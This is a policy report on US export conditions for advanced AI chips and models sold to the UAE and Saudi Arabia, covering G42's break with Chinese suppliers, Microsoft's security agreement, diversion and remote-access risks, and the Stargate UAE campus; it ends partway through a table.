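# Conditions on Advanced AI Chips and Models for Non-Democratic Partners

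## What is traded and why conditions are attached

Large AI models run on specialized processors that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best of these advanced AI chips, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have them. Buyers in the Gulf monarchies have needed its permission since 2023. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want very large numbers of chips, and the US government has agreed to supply them with conditions. Partners are expected to drop Chinese suppliers, leave much of the computing under American control, keep the chips where the exporter delivered them and check who uses them. In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring a license for sales to the Emirati government and the Emirati company G42, so it is unclear how many of these conditions still bind them.

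### The partners and their companies

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both non-democratic partners, meaning states whose citizens cannot remove their rulers in free elections and which receive AI technology under an agreement with a Western government or company. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and in the UAE seven hereditary rulers choose the president from among themselves. Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties worldwide, rated both countries Not Free in its 2025 survey and gave each fewer than 20 points out of 100. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which bases its ratings on the judgments of country experts, classes both as closed autocracies, its label for states without multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature. Neither country has an opposition party or a free press that could expose a broken promise in a chip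 deal, so outsiders have to check compliance.

Three state-linked companies do most of the buying and investing. G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and it gave up Huawei equipment in the course of forming its American partnerships. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so he is a senior figure in a state that might want to break the assurances his company gives Washington. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI at home and abroad. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a firm affiliated with President Trump's family. Humain, the Saudi counterpart, launched in May 2025. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it.

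### What each side wants

An advanced AI model requires data, algorithms, chips, and data centers with enough power to run the chips. The United States has a monopoly on only one of these, the design of advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations column *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025). The Gulf states lack chips and trained people but have money, energy and accommodating regulators.

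In mid-2025 Gulf officials hoped to make the region a third center of AI after the United States and China, with firms able to train their own frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Some observers also saw the investments as a bid for American protection once oil matters less. Chavez (2025) writes in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that Humain aims to process 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American firms operating there. By comparison, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, the largest AI cluster in the world when the Gulf deals were announced, had 200,000 high-end chips.

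Deliveries have been far smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain, which Just Security estimates is enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Only a first batch, of undisclosed size, had reached G42 by July 2026. Even before the Iran war, Saudi officials had begun talking more about applying AI than about training new models.

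For the United States, the attractions are capital, customers and electricity. The Commerce Department puts Emirati direct investment in the country at more than $1 trillion. Chip designers and cloud companies gain a market. Building data centers in the United States is slow because permits and grid connections take time, and some cities oppose new ones. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that San Francisco and Oakland both passed temporary bans on new data centers in October 2026. A study for San Francisco's planners estimated that one 50-megawatt facility could use as much electricity as 25,000 homes. At that rate, the one-gigawatt first phase of the AI campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi would use as much electricity as 500,000 homes.

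The strategic aim is to distance the Gulf from China by having its data centers built on American chips and cloud software instead of by Huawei. This separation has limits because China is one of the Gulf's largest trading partners. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025) pointed out that much of the money Gulf states have promised to American projects comes from selling oil to China.

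War has since made the bargain less attractive to American companies. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still down in August. Just Security estimated the cost to a new project by assuming a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending. Under those fairly mild assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

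### How American law follows a chip abroad

American export controls still apply to a product after it is sold. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). For example, the controls cover a server that an Emirati company sells to another company in the Emirates. They also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, such as Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

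The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Whether a sale needs an export license depends on what the chip can do, where it is going and who will receive it. On paper, BIS requires a license for the most capable chips worldwide. But according to the July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it enforces the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. Saudi buyers still need a license, as do most Emirati buyers, apart from the government and the companies BIS has named.

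A license is permission for a particular export, and BIS can attach binding conditions to it. For example, it can approve a set number of chips for one buyer and require reports on their use. These conditions are hard to enforce abroad. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but American officials have no police powers in Abu Dhabi and need consent to inspect a data center. They can punish an American exporter or refuse the next shipment, but refusal only hurts a buyer who still needs more chips.

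AI models raise a further problem because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan to control advanced AI exports worldwide, covered weights as well as chips. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and in July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that no replacement was planned, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Protection of weights in the Gulf therefore depends heavily on agreements between companies and on the conditions attached to the chips.

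### Owning, hosting and renting

The owner, the host and the user of a chip can be three different parties. The owner paid for the chip and can sell it or decide who uses it. The host supplies the building, electricity, cooling and guards, and so has physical access to the chip. A user who rents the chip pays for time on it, sends a program and data over a network, and gets the results back without touching the hardware.

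Two Saudi projects show how much the arrangements differ. Amazon's cloud division is building an "AI Zone" with Humain, and Amazon will run the cloud there. Humain is also building data centers around Nvidia chips, which it will own and operate itself. Chavez describes the usual Gulf arrangement as hybrid sovereignty, in which the local government pays for and houses the equipment while American firms keep control of critical functions. American firms have much less of that control in the Nvidia project, though both projects count as American technology in the Gulf.

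Export law is weakest on renting computing power, because nothing physical moves. For data centers in the Gulf, the US government limited remote use by Chinese customers through conditions in export licenses. When a buyer no longer needs a license, those conditions no longer apply, as Just Security noted of the July rule. BIS wrote in the same rule that buyers on its approved list must still meet separate license requirements for dangerous uses and users. But for G42's new purchases, BIS has given up the license in which it used to set the terms.

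### Four risks

The most familiar danger is diversion, in which a chip reaches a place or an owner that the exporter was not allowed to supply. A server can leave a warehouse under false papers, or pass through several trading companies until nobody can say who has it. The UAE is an obvious concern because so much of the world's cargo passes through it. In the rule that loosened the controls, BIS acknowledged that illicit procurement networks might exploit the country's favorable status and transport links.

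Remote access gives Chinese users the same computing power from a chip without moving it. An inspector could count every processor in the building and find none missing, but would not learn who had used them. CFR cites ample evidence that Chinese firms have used shell companies to rent leading American chips from cloud providers in Southeast Asia. The remedy is customer screening, which means finding out who is renting the chips, who owns that customer and what the customer runs. Screening is harder than counting chips because ownership can be hidden behind several layers of companies and training jobs are not labeled by purpose.

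Theft of model weights could harm an American developer more than the loss of some hardware. The thief gets the product of an expensive training run as a file, and the original stays in place, so the victim may not notice. A data center that serves a model to customers has to hold the model's weights in some form. The building's operators, or an intelligence service with leverage over them, are then much closer to the file than if the model stayed in the United States. Just Security warned in August 2026 that protecting weights from cyber theft may become harder in the Gulf now that the US government has less visibility and legal authority there.

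The host government may also misuse the technology, for surveillance and repression at home or for military purposes abroad. Chips that are where they should be, with a lawful owner and an approved customer, can still help the police track dissidents. Safeguards against China do not address this risk, and a government focused on rivalry with China has less reason to care about it than about the other three.

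The partner can promise to guard its chips and screen its customers, but it cannot rule out an Iranian missile strike on the data center.

### Exclude, attach conditions, or sell freely

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has called for keeping chips in democratic countries, Just Security reported in 2025. The main argument for exclusion is that large data centers run for years, during which a ruler whom nobody can vote out may change his mind. Just Security wrote that if AI became important enough to Gulf governments, they might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or try to seize the chips. Washington could cut off further sales, but it could not recover chips it had already sent. An unnamed US official said that the G42 deal could put the most powerful training facility of 2029 in the UAE. If that is even roughly right, the United States would be staking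 a lot on the goodwill of one ruling family. Exclusion would also suit Anthropic's business, because the company competes with OpenAI, a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus. Anthropic has also supported a weaker limit, the diffusion rule, which would have capped Gulf purchases without ending them.

Pablo Chavez concedes that the Gulf partners are not democracies but argues for working with them on conditions. He argues that a buyer who needs American chips will accept American operators, security rules and audits, and that once these are part of the infrastructure, they influence how the country uses AI. Refusing to sell, in his view, gives up that influence and lets suppliers who ask for less make the sale. Chavez had reservations about the deals as they stood in October 2025. He warned that without working oversight and continued American leverage they could become American in name only, and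 he wanted formal, enforceable rules instead of one-off bargains. His argument depends on enforcement, because conditions that nobody checks would give the partner as much as an unconditional sale and also lead the US government to believe it was protected.

David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser in 2025, complained that the Washington bureaucracy wanted to control technology when it should let private companies get on with the work. The administration defended the Gulf deals by arguing that China would sell if the United States did not. There is a serious economic argument for selling. Engineers who learn on one company's chips write software for those chips, and their employers then tend to buy the next generation from the same supplier. When a large customer settles on American technology, Huawei loses revenue it could have used to improve its own. On this view, restrictions make Huawei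 a stronger competitor by sending it customers who would otherwise have bought American chips.

The strength of that argument depends on whether China has chips to sell. In 2025 it had few. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. Just Security cited public estimates that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips that year, fewer than Chinese buyers wanted and fewer than the UAE alone hoped to import each year from the United States. The Chinese chips were also less powerful than American ones. So the Gulf states had no comparable alternative then, and the United States could have asked for a lot in return. Chavez expected this advantage to shrink as Chinese chips and cloud services improved, which is a much stronger reason to settle firm terms early than to do without them.

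American policy has nonetheless moved toward free sale, but only for favored buyers. BIS defended the July rule by citing the UAE's own export control system, its investments and its help against Iran. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the national security risks. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in exchange and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It found only a reported promise that G42 would become a US company with mostly American investors.

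### Pax Silica

The UAE also belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that tries to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers, and to make them less dependent on China. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the UAE and Qatar followed in January 2026. By August there were 25 signatories, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's timeline, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The signatories include Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and Germany. The European Union has also signed, and the Netherlands takes part as a partner without having signed. Saudi Arabia is not a member. Members do not have to be democracies, since Kazakhstan, the UAE and Qatar have all joined.

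On November 15, 2026, ten members, including the UAE and Qatar, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection, planned five working groups, and called for stronger enforcement of their national policies against undue access to sensitive technology. For chip sales, the new declaration is useful mainly as a public commitment that the United States can cite in dealings with the UAE. The founding declaration is not binding, and none of the reported commitments would let American officials inspect an Emirati data center.

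### Timeline

- **October 2023:** BIS extends its license requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
- **April 2024:** Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding security agreement. In September Washington approves chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration drops that rule and announces AI deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
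- **November 2025:** The Commerce Department authorizes exports of 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain.
- **January 2026:** The UAE joins Pax Silica.
- **March 2026:** Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain go offline as Iran attacks data centers in the Gulf.
- **July 2026:** BIS lets the Emirati government and G42 buy advanced AI chips without a license.
- **November 2026:** The UAE signs the San Francisco Declaration.
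- **December 2026:** Four months remain until April 6, 2027, when the license-free status of G42 and its affiliate Core42 expires unless BIS gives further notice, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, another law firm's briefing.

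## Removing Chinese equipment and investments

G42 is the main test of whether a partner will drop its Chinese suppliers, because its data centers ran on Huawei equipment and it owned shares in Chinese technology companies. In 2023 it reached an understanding with American officials that it would pull back from China. Microsoft's investment and the first chip exports came afterwards.

### G42's Chinese connections

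Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. In 2023 the business magazine The Wire China searched Chinese corporate records and found that Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015. In 2017 Pegasus agreed with Huawei to develop "smart city" and public safety technology together. G42 later opened two Chinese subsidiaries. The executive in charge of both had been chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI firm that the United States sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping China to oppress and monitor its Uyghur minority.

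G42 also invested in China. In 2019 it put money into a 3D printing company and an online retailer. In 2023 it set up the $10 billion 42X Fund, with an office in Shanghai. The fund took a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and invested in a subsidiary of the retailer JD.com. G42's health business ran a Covid vaccine trial with the Chinese drug company Sinopharm and announced a testing laboratory with BGI, a genetics company. The United States sanctioned three BGI units in March 2023.

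American officials worried more about the equipment than about the shares. Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to government officials cited in a New York Times report that Fortune (2023) summarized. Officials feared that American technology would reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. The Decoder, citing the same report, noted that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised the company's Chinese ties with Sheikh Tahnoon in person.

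### The 2023 understanding

BIS negotiated privately with G42 during 2023. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), citing people familiar with the talks, reported an understanding that G42 would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. Nobody has published the terms. The obvious punishment was to add G42 to the Entity List, BIS's register of restricted foreign companies. American firms need a license to supply controlled goods to a listed company, and BIS often refuses to grant one. A listing would have been close to fatal for a company that wanted to build its business on Nvidia chips.

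G42 publicly broke with China in stages. A senior representative later said that in November 2023 the company had sold its passive holdings in ByteDance and two former Huawei businesses, the server maker xFusion and the phone brand Honor. In December G42 announced that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers and buy American equipment. Fortune (2023) quoted Peng as telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." In February 2024 the 42X Fund announced that it had divested all its investments in China.

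The representative who described the share sales called them voluntary. That may be partly true, since G42 had strong commercial reasons to choose the country with the better chips. But G42 chose while BIS was threatening to punish it, and the threat was credible because the company had no other comparable supplier.

### Microsoft's investment

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which would replace some of the Chinese technology it was giving up. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft would get much of its investment back as G42 paid for Azure.

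The US government wanted the deal. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped broker it and told the New York Times that in emerging technology a company could not be in both the Chinese and the American camp. In an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2024), Smith said the government had strongly encouraged the deal. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment in UAE AI* (Lim, 2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the deal two months later as a way to offer Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei in a region where the United States has a strong military or economic presence.

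G42 does not seem to have needed the cash. Its executives told researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that they had at first wanted only a partnership agreement. The CSIS study, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* (January 2025), is the most detailed public account of the company's break with China. The researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, interviewed officials and executives, and toured one data center. The Emirati embassy helped arrange some of the meetings, and most of the study's information about G42's conduct came from G42 and Microsoft.

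### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

The security agreement behind the investment has a misleading name, because no government is a party to it. G42 and Microsoft signed it after consulting the American and Emirati governments, and each company gave assurances to its own government. The two countries had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology at the time, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report based on interviews with Smith and other executives.

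Neither company has published the text, so the public knows the duties mostly from Microsoft's summaries. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that both companies must meet or exceed American standards in these areas:

- cybersecurity and the physical security of buildings
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible use of AI
- customer screening, or "know your customer" checks

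Executives told Reuters that G42 may not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models and must follow American regulations as they change. CSIS, citing the news site Semafor, added that G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or with militaries.

The most unusual part of the agreement lets Microsoft impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitration is a private trial before judges whom the parties choose, and courts in most countries will enforce the result. Microsoft would therefore not have to sue G42 in the courts of the UAE, whose national security adviser chairs the company. If Microsoft won, it could seize G42's assets in many other countries. This is a sensible design for a contract with a state-linked company in an autocracy.

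Its weakness is that Microsoft has to choose to use it. Microsoft owns part of G42, sells it cloud services and depends on its goodwill to operate in the Emirates, so a public penalty would hurt Microsoft too. The US government has a stronger interest in punishing a breach, but it is not a party to the contract and has no announced right to start an arbitration. It can press Microsoft to act or withhold export licenses. Withholding licenses was a stronger threat before July 2026, while G42 still needed a license for its own purchases.

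Less is known about auditing. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system on industry best practices and auditing standards, but outsiders cannot tell from this who the auditors are or what they have found. Semafor reported in 2024 that contractors for the US Defense Department audited Microsoft-operated G42 data centers for security gaps that China could exploit. If so, someone other than the two companies has inspected those data centers, but a security audit of Microsoft-run facilities would not show what equipment G42 keeps in its other buildings.

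The size of the penalties, the breaches that trigger them and the length of the agreement remain secret. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers Chinese equipment. Microsoft's two public summaries and the description on the Emirati embassy's website do not mention such equipment. The promise to remove Huawei hardware may rest only on the unpublished understanding with BIS, in which case the London arbitrators could not enforce it.

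The partnership was planned in two phases. In the first, Microsoft would keep sensitive technology from G42, and in the second it might export chips and model weights. In May 2024 Smith had not settled how to protect the weights. Nobody could yet encrypt them while a model was running, and one idea was a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data center with its own entry restrictions. Asked how the Commerce Department would approve the second phase, Smith described the provisions as informal and relied on Raimondo to make clear what she would accept. Such an arrangement depends on who is commerce secretary, and Raimondo left that post in January 2025.

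### What removing hardware can and cannot do

A server's manufacturer supplies its firmware, the built-in code that starts the machine and controls its parts, along with any updates. Many servers also have a small separate computer that lets technicians restart or reconfigure them over a network. A manufacturer could hide a backdoor in any of these, either on its own initiative or on the orders of an intelligence service. Network switches are a particular concern in data centers that mix equipment from different manufacturers, because traffic between other companies' machines passes through them. American officials allege that Huawei's devices leave customers open to Chinese espionage, which Huawei has long denied.

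A simpler route to access is through the supplier's engineers, who often install and repair complicated equipment. They may hold passwords, connect from abroad or walk through halls where other firms' chips are running. Once the equipment is removed, they no longer have a reason to be there.

Removal also makes the customer less dependent on a Chinese supplier, which could otherwise withhold spare parts and updates when its government was displeased. The customer instead becomes more dependent on American suppliers, which Microsoft regards as a benefit. One of its senior executives told CSIS that returning to Huawei's AI systems might soon be prohibitively difficult for the UAE. The CSIS paper questions this, with good reason, because large AI companies already use several clouds and types of chip, and G42 was doing the same. It was the largest customer of the chip startup Cerebras, had begun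 buying from Qualcomm and wanted software that would hide the differences between chips from its own customers. Cerebras and Qualcomm are both American, but the same software would make it easier to move to Chinese chips later.

Removing Chinese equipment and investments does not recover what G42 has already passed on. Engineers who have worked with Chinese partners remember what they learned, and partners keep any software they have copied. Removal also does not prevent remote access, since a Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a building that contains no Chinese equipment. In January 2024, a congressional committee objected to G42 partly out of concern that Huawei might use such partners to reach advanced hardware and cloud services that export controls denied it.

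### Evidence that the equipment is gone

A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, which is more than Microsoft invested in G42. But another representative admitted that a sizable part of the equipment had already lost much of its value, so the actual loss was smaller. Data centers also replace their servers every few years, so G42 would soon have replaced some of this equipment even without American pressure.

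The best corroboration comes from Microsoft officials, who said their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and thrown away. Microsoft had reason to look carefully because it was about to entrust its own technology to G42, but it also had an interest in vouching for the company, since its export licenses depended on Washington believing G42's account.

CSIS cited China's silence as another reason for doubt. Beijing has retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, but it did not publicly object to G42's decision, which could point to a quiet understanding between the two governments. The silence could also be innocent, since G42 had presumably already paid for the machines and China may not have wanted to quarrel with an important trading partner over one company.

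G42 likely removed a large amount of Huawei equipment, but it is harder to say whether it removed all of it. An auditor could find out by matching each machine's purchase record to a disposal record, then checking what was still connected to the network. Neither G42 nor the US government has published anything like that. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story from May 2025, reported only that G42 had begun removing Chinese hardware.

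### Where the shares went

The record on investments is worse, because the Chinese assets moved from one of Sheikh Tahnoon's businesses to another. Bloomberg (2024) reported in July that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over management of the 42X Fund, including its stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a conglomerate that the sheikh chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, owns most of that conglomerate and is also G42's parent company.

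This is hard to reconcile with the fund's announcement five months earlier that it had divested all its investments in China. The CSIS paper concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment. It noted that Lunate also advertised a fund tracking Chinese and Hong Kong shares, with Alibaba as its largest holding. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report from Senate Banking Committee Democrats, went further and suggested that G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing. It cited the Bloomberg article for this and offered no new evidence about the transfer.

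Bloomberg's sources did not know exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets, so it is unclear whether G42 broke its promise. It may have complied if it promised only that G42 itself would hold no Chinese shares, but the people who control G42 still had a stake in Chinese technology, which American officials may have wanted to prevent. A good agreement would have named the ultimate owner and barred transfers to companies under the same control, as commercial contracts routinely do.

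The shares matter less for security than the servers did. A small stake in ByteDance does not give anyone access to Nvidia chips, although it maintains contacts with Chinese executives and gives the owner an interest in their success. The transfer is more worrying as evidence of how Sheikh Tahnoon's companies treat a commitment to Washington when they can easily get around it.

### What Congress asked for

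Members of Congress had been pressing for tougher terms before the Microsoft deal. On January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Raimondo to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. Gallagher alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned firms, and that Peng was affiliated with a network of companies developing technology with military uses. He asked for a written explanation by February 2 for any company that Commerce decided not to list. Three months later, Commerce was helping to broker Microsoft's investment.

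Two Republican chairmen, Michael McCaul of the foreign affairs committee and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, tried again in July. In a letter to Sullivan, they asked for an official assessment of G42's links to the Chinese state from the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the judgments of American intelligence agencies (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They wanted to see it before G42 received any technology, services or research. They also asked for a briefing before the partnership entered its second phase, which they thought needed much stronger safeguards than the first. They noted that the Emirati president had recently been in Beijing, where he reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

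The chairmen asked for an independent check because Congress otherwise had to rely on what the companies and the administration told it. In September the Commerce Department approved chips for a data center that Microsoft would run. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties while drafting its agreement with G42 and changed the text in response to their suggestions.

### The missile report

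On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarized the claims. Two of the Financial Times's sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. American officials believed the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

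It was unclear from the report whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington research institute, called G42's involvement unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). The Senate Democrats, however, wrote that G42 had reportedly been caught providing "U.S. technology". Middle East Eye's summary does not support that detail, which matters because American export law applies to American technology abroad but might not have covered software that G42 had developed without any.

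Peng defends G42's record by saying that the company has since earned American trust. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that it had spent more than two years building a track record as a reliable partner.

The alleged transfer took place before the 2023 understanding, so it does not show that G42 broke its promises, but it does illustrate a risk they could fail to cover. Removing Huawei's servers guards against Huawei taking a customer's information without permission. In this case, if the intelligence was right, G42 handed the technology over itself. Preventing that would require control over what G42 gives to others, wherever they are.

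The report also had strikingly little effect. Burnham called for an intelligence review and wanted the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and perhaps revoking existing licenses. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department authorized advanced chips for G42. Officials had debated the 2022 intelligence when it arrived, so the government may have already taken it into account. If so, it has not explained its reasoning.

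### Humain

For Humain, an assurance about Huawei is mainly a promise not to buy its equipment in the future. The Saudi company is new and has planned its large data centers around American chips, so it has much less old equipment to replace than G42 had. A promise not to buy equipment is easier to check than a promise to remove it, because inspectors can examine deliveries as they arrive instead of searching for equipment still in place. It is also easier to reverse, since a company can place an order with Huawei at any time.

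A former senior American official told Middle East Eye in November 2025 that the Saudis "might be a little better" and that the UAE would not be loyal to the United States. That is one person's impression, and Humain has had little time to prove it right or wrong. A promise from Humain would not bind the many other companies that the Saudi government owns or controls, which could still buy from any supplier.

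### Huawei and Alibaba in the same country

BIS made its agreement with G42, so G42's promises do not bind the rest of the UAE. Reuters reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were both still operating in the country in May 2025, more than a year after G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers.

The clearest example is e&, the state-owned telecommunications company formerly called Etisalat. In 2022 it launched a computing platform for 5G networks with Huawei, months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, while G42 was publicly leaving China, e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centers. That October it announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. According to CSIS, e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. A company doing business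 with Huawei therefore had a large stake in the developer of facilities meant for American chips.

American and Chinese companies sometimes use the same data center. Microsoft, Dell and Huawei, for example, had all reportedly signed up as customers of a solar-powered data center in Dubai. This is not necessarily dangerous, because data centers everywhere keep customers in separate locked areas, but it can give Chinese engineers a legitimate reason to enter a site where American equipment is running. Traffic between data centers may also cross telephone networks that Huawei helped to build. Encryption protects the contents of that traffic, but it doesn't prevent someone from cutting the connection or recording who is communicating with whom.

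Emirati officials openly acknowledge that the separation is partial. One told CSIS that decoupling from China was necessary "in that isolated part of our economy" where the UAE works with the United States on sensitive technology. Another called a complete break "anathema" to the country's policymakers. The UAE's non-oil trade with China was worth $82 billion in 2023, and the two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024. Huawei's role in Emirati 5G networks had already been a point of dispute in the failed sale of American F-35 fighter jets.

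There is a reasonable case for accepting this. The United States trades heavily with China itself, and it would struggle to persuade the UAE to give up its largest trading partner in exchange for chips. The CSIS paper called full decoupling unrealistic and asked whether the UAE could set credible boundaries around strategic technology. That seems the right standard. But the boundaries would have to cover every company that handles American chips or connects to the buildings that house them, along with its owners, so a promise from G42 alone is much too narrow.

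Only the Emirati government could make a promise covering all Emirati companies. In May 2025 it committed to aligning its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to preventing the diversion of American technology, according to the White House. As the White House described them, those commitments concern American goods and do not require Emirati companies to stop buying Chinese ones.

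The United States could offer the UAE a better export classification in return. An Emirati official told CSIS that American export rules were clear about individual companies but not about the country as a whole. The government was therefore reluctant to separate further from China until it knew what would earn the better classification. American negotiators could have listed the Chinese suppliers to remove or the Emirati companies that had to follow G42's example. Instead, the United States moved the UAE into a favored export group in July 2026 without announcing any such requirement. The Emirati ambassador's assurance on the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* page that his country is "not hedging" is a statement of intent and does not commit e& to any action.

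The reported promise that G42 would become a US company had a nine-month deadline, according to Mattone (2026) in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, from the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. Even if G42 meets it, e& can keep buying from Huawei.

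## American ownership and operation of data centers

If an American company runs a data center, the US government doesn't need to rely as much on the partner's promises. The company can turn away a barred customer itself, and American courts can punish it if it breaks American law. The Gulf agreements of 2025 therefore gave American firms a large role in running the computing. In Abu Dhabi, though, Emirati companies own most of what the American firms are supposed to run.

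### The May 2025 agreement

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and a plan for the largest AI campus outside the United States. The campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, drawing on nuclear, solar and gas power. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and several American companies would help operate it. The computing would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud businesses, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to work together to improve customer screening.

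G42, an Emirati company, has its own cloud business. If that business counts as an approved provider, G42 could run some of the computing reserved for approved providers.

The figure of 500,000 imported chips a year, including 100,000 for G42, comes from press reports. After the July 2026 rule, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, an article in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, still described the figure as reported. Officials have confirmed only the authorization of 35,000 chips in November 2025 and a first delivery, which the Emirati ambassador announced in May 2026 without saying how many chips it included.

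The reported split came closest to guaranteeing that Americans would control most of the computing. But the July rule sets no annual limit for approved buyers, so under export law G42 could now import far more than 100,000 chips a year, even if American firms imported none.

### Who owns and runs the campus

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. The partners announced in SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with Cisco contributing network security. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 also pays for the buildings. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* identifies the developer as Khazna, G42's data center company. In its database of large data centers, the research group Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of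 the chips and OpenAI as their user (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*).

| Part of Stargate UAE | Owner | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
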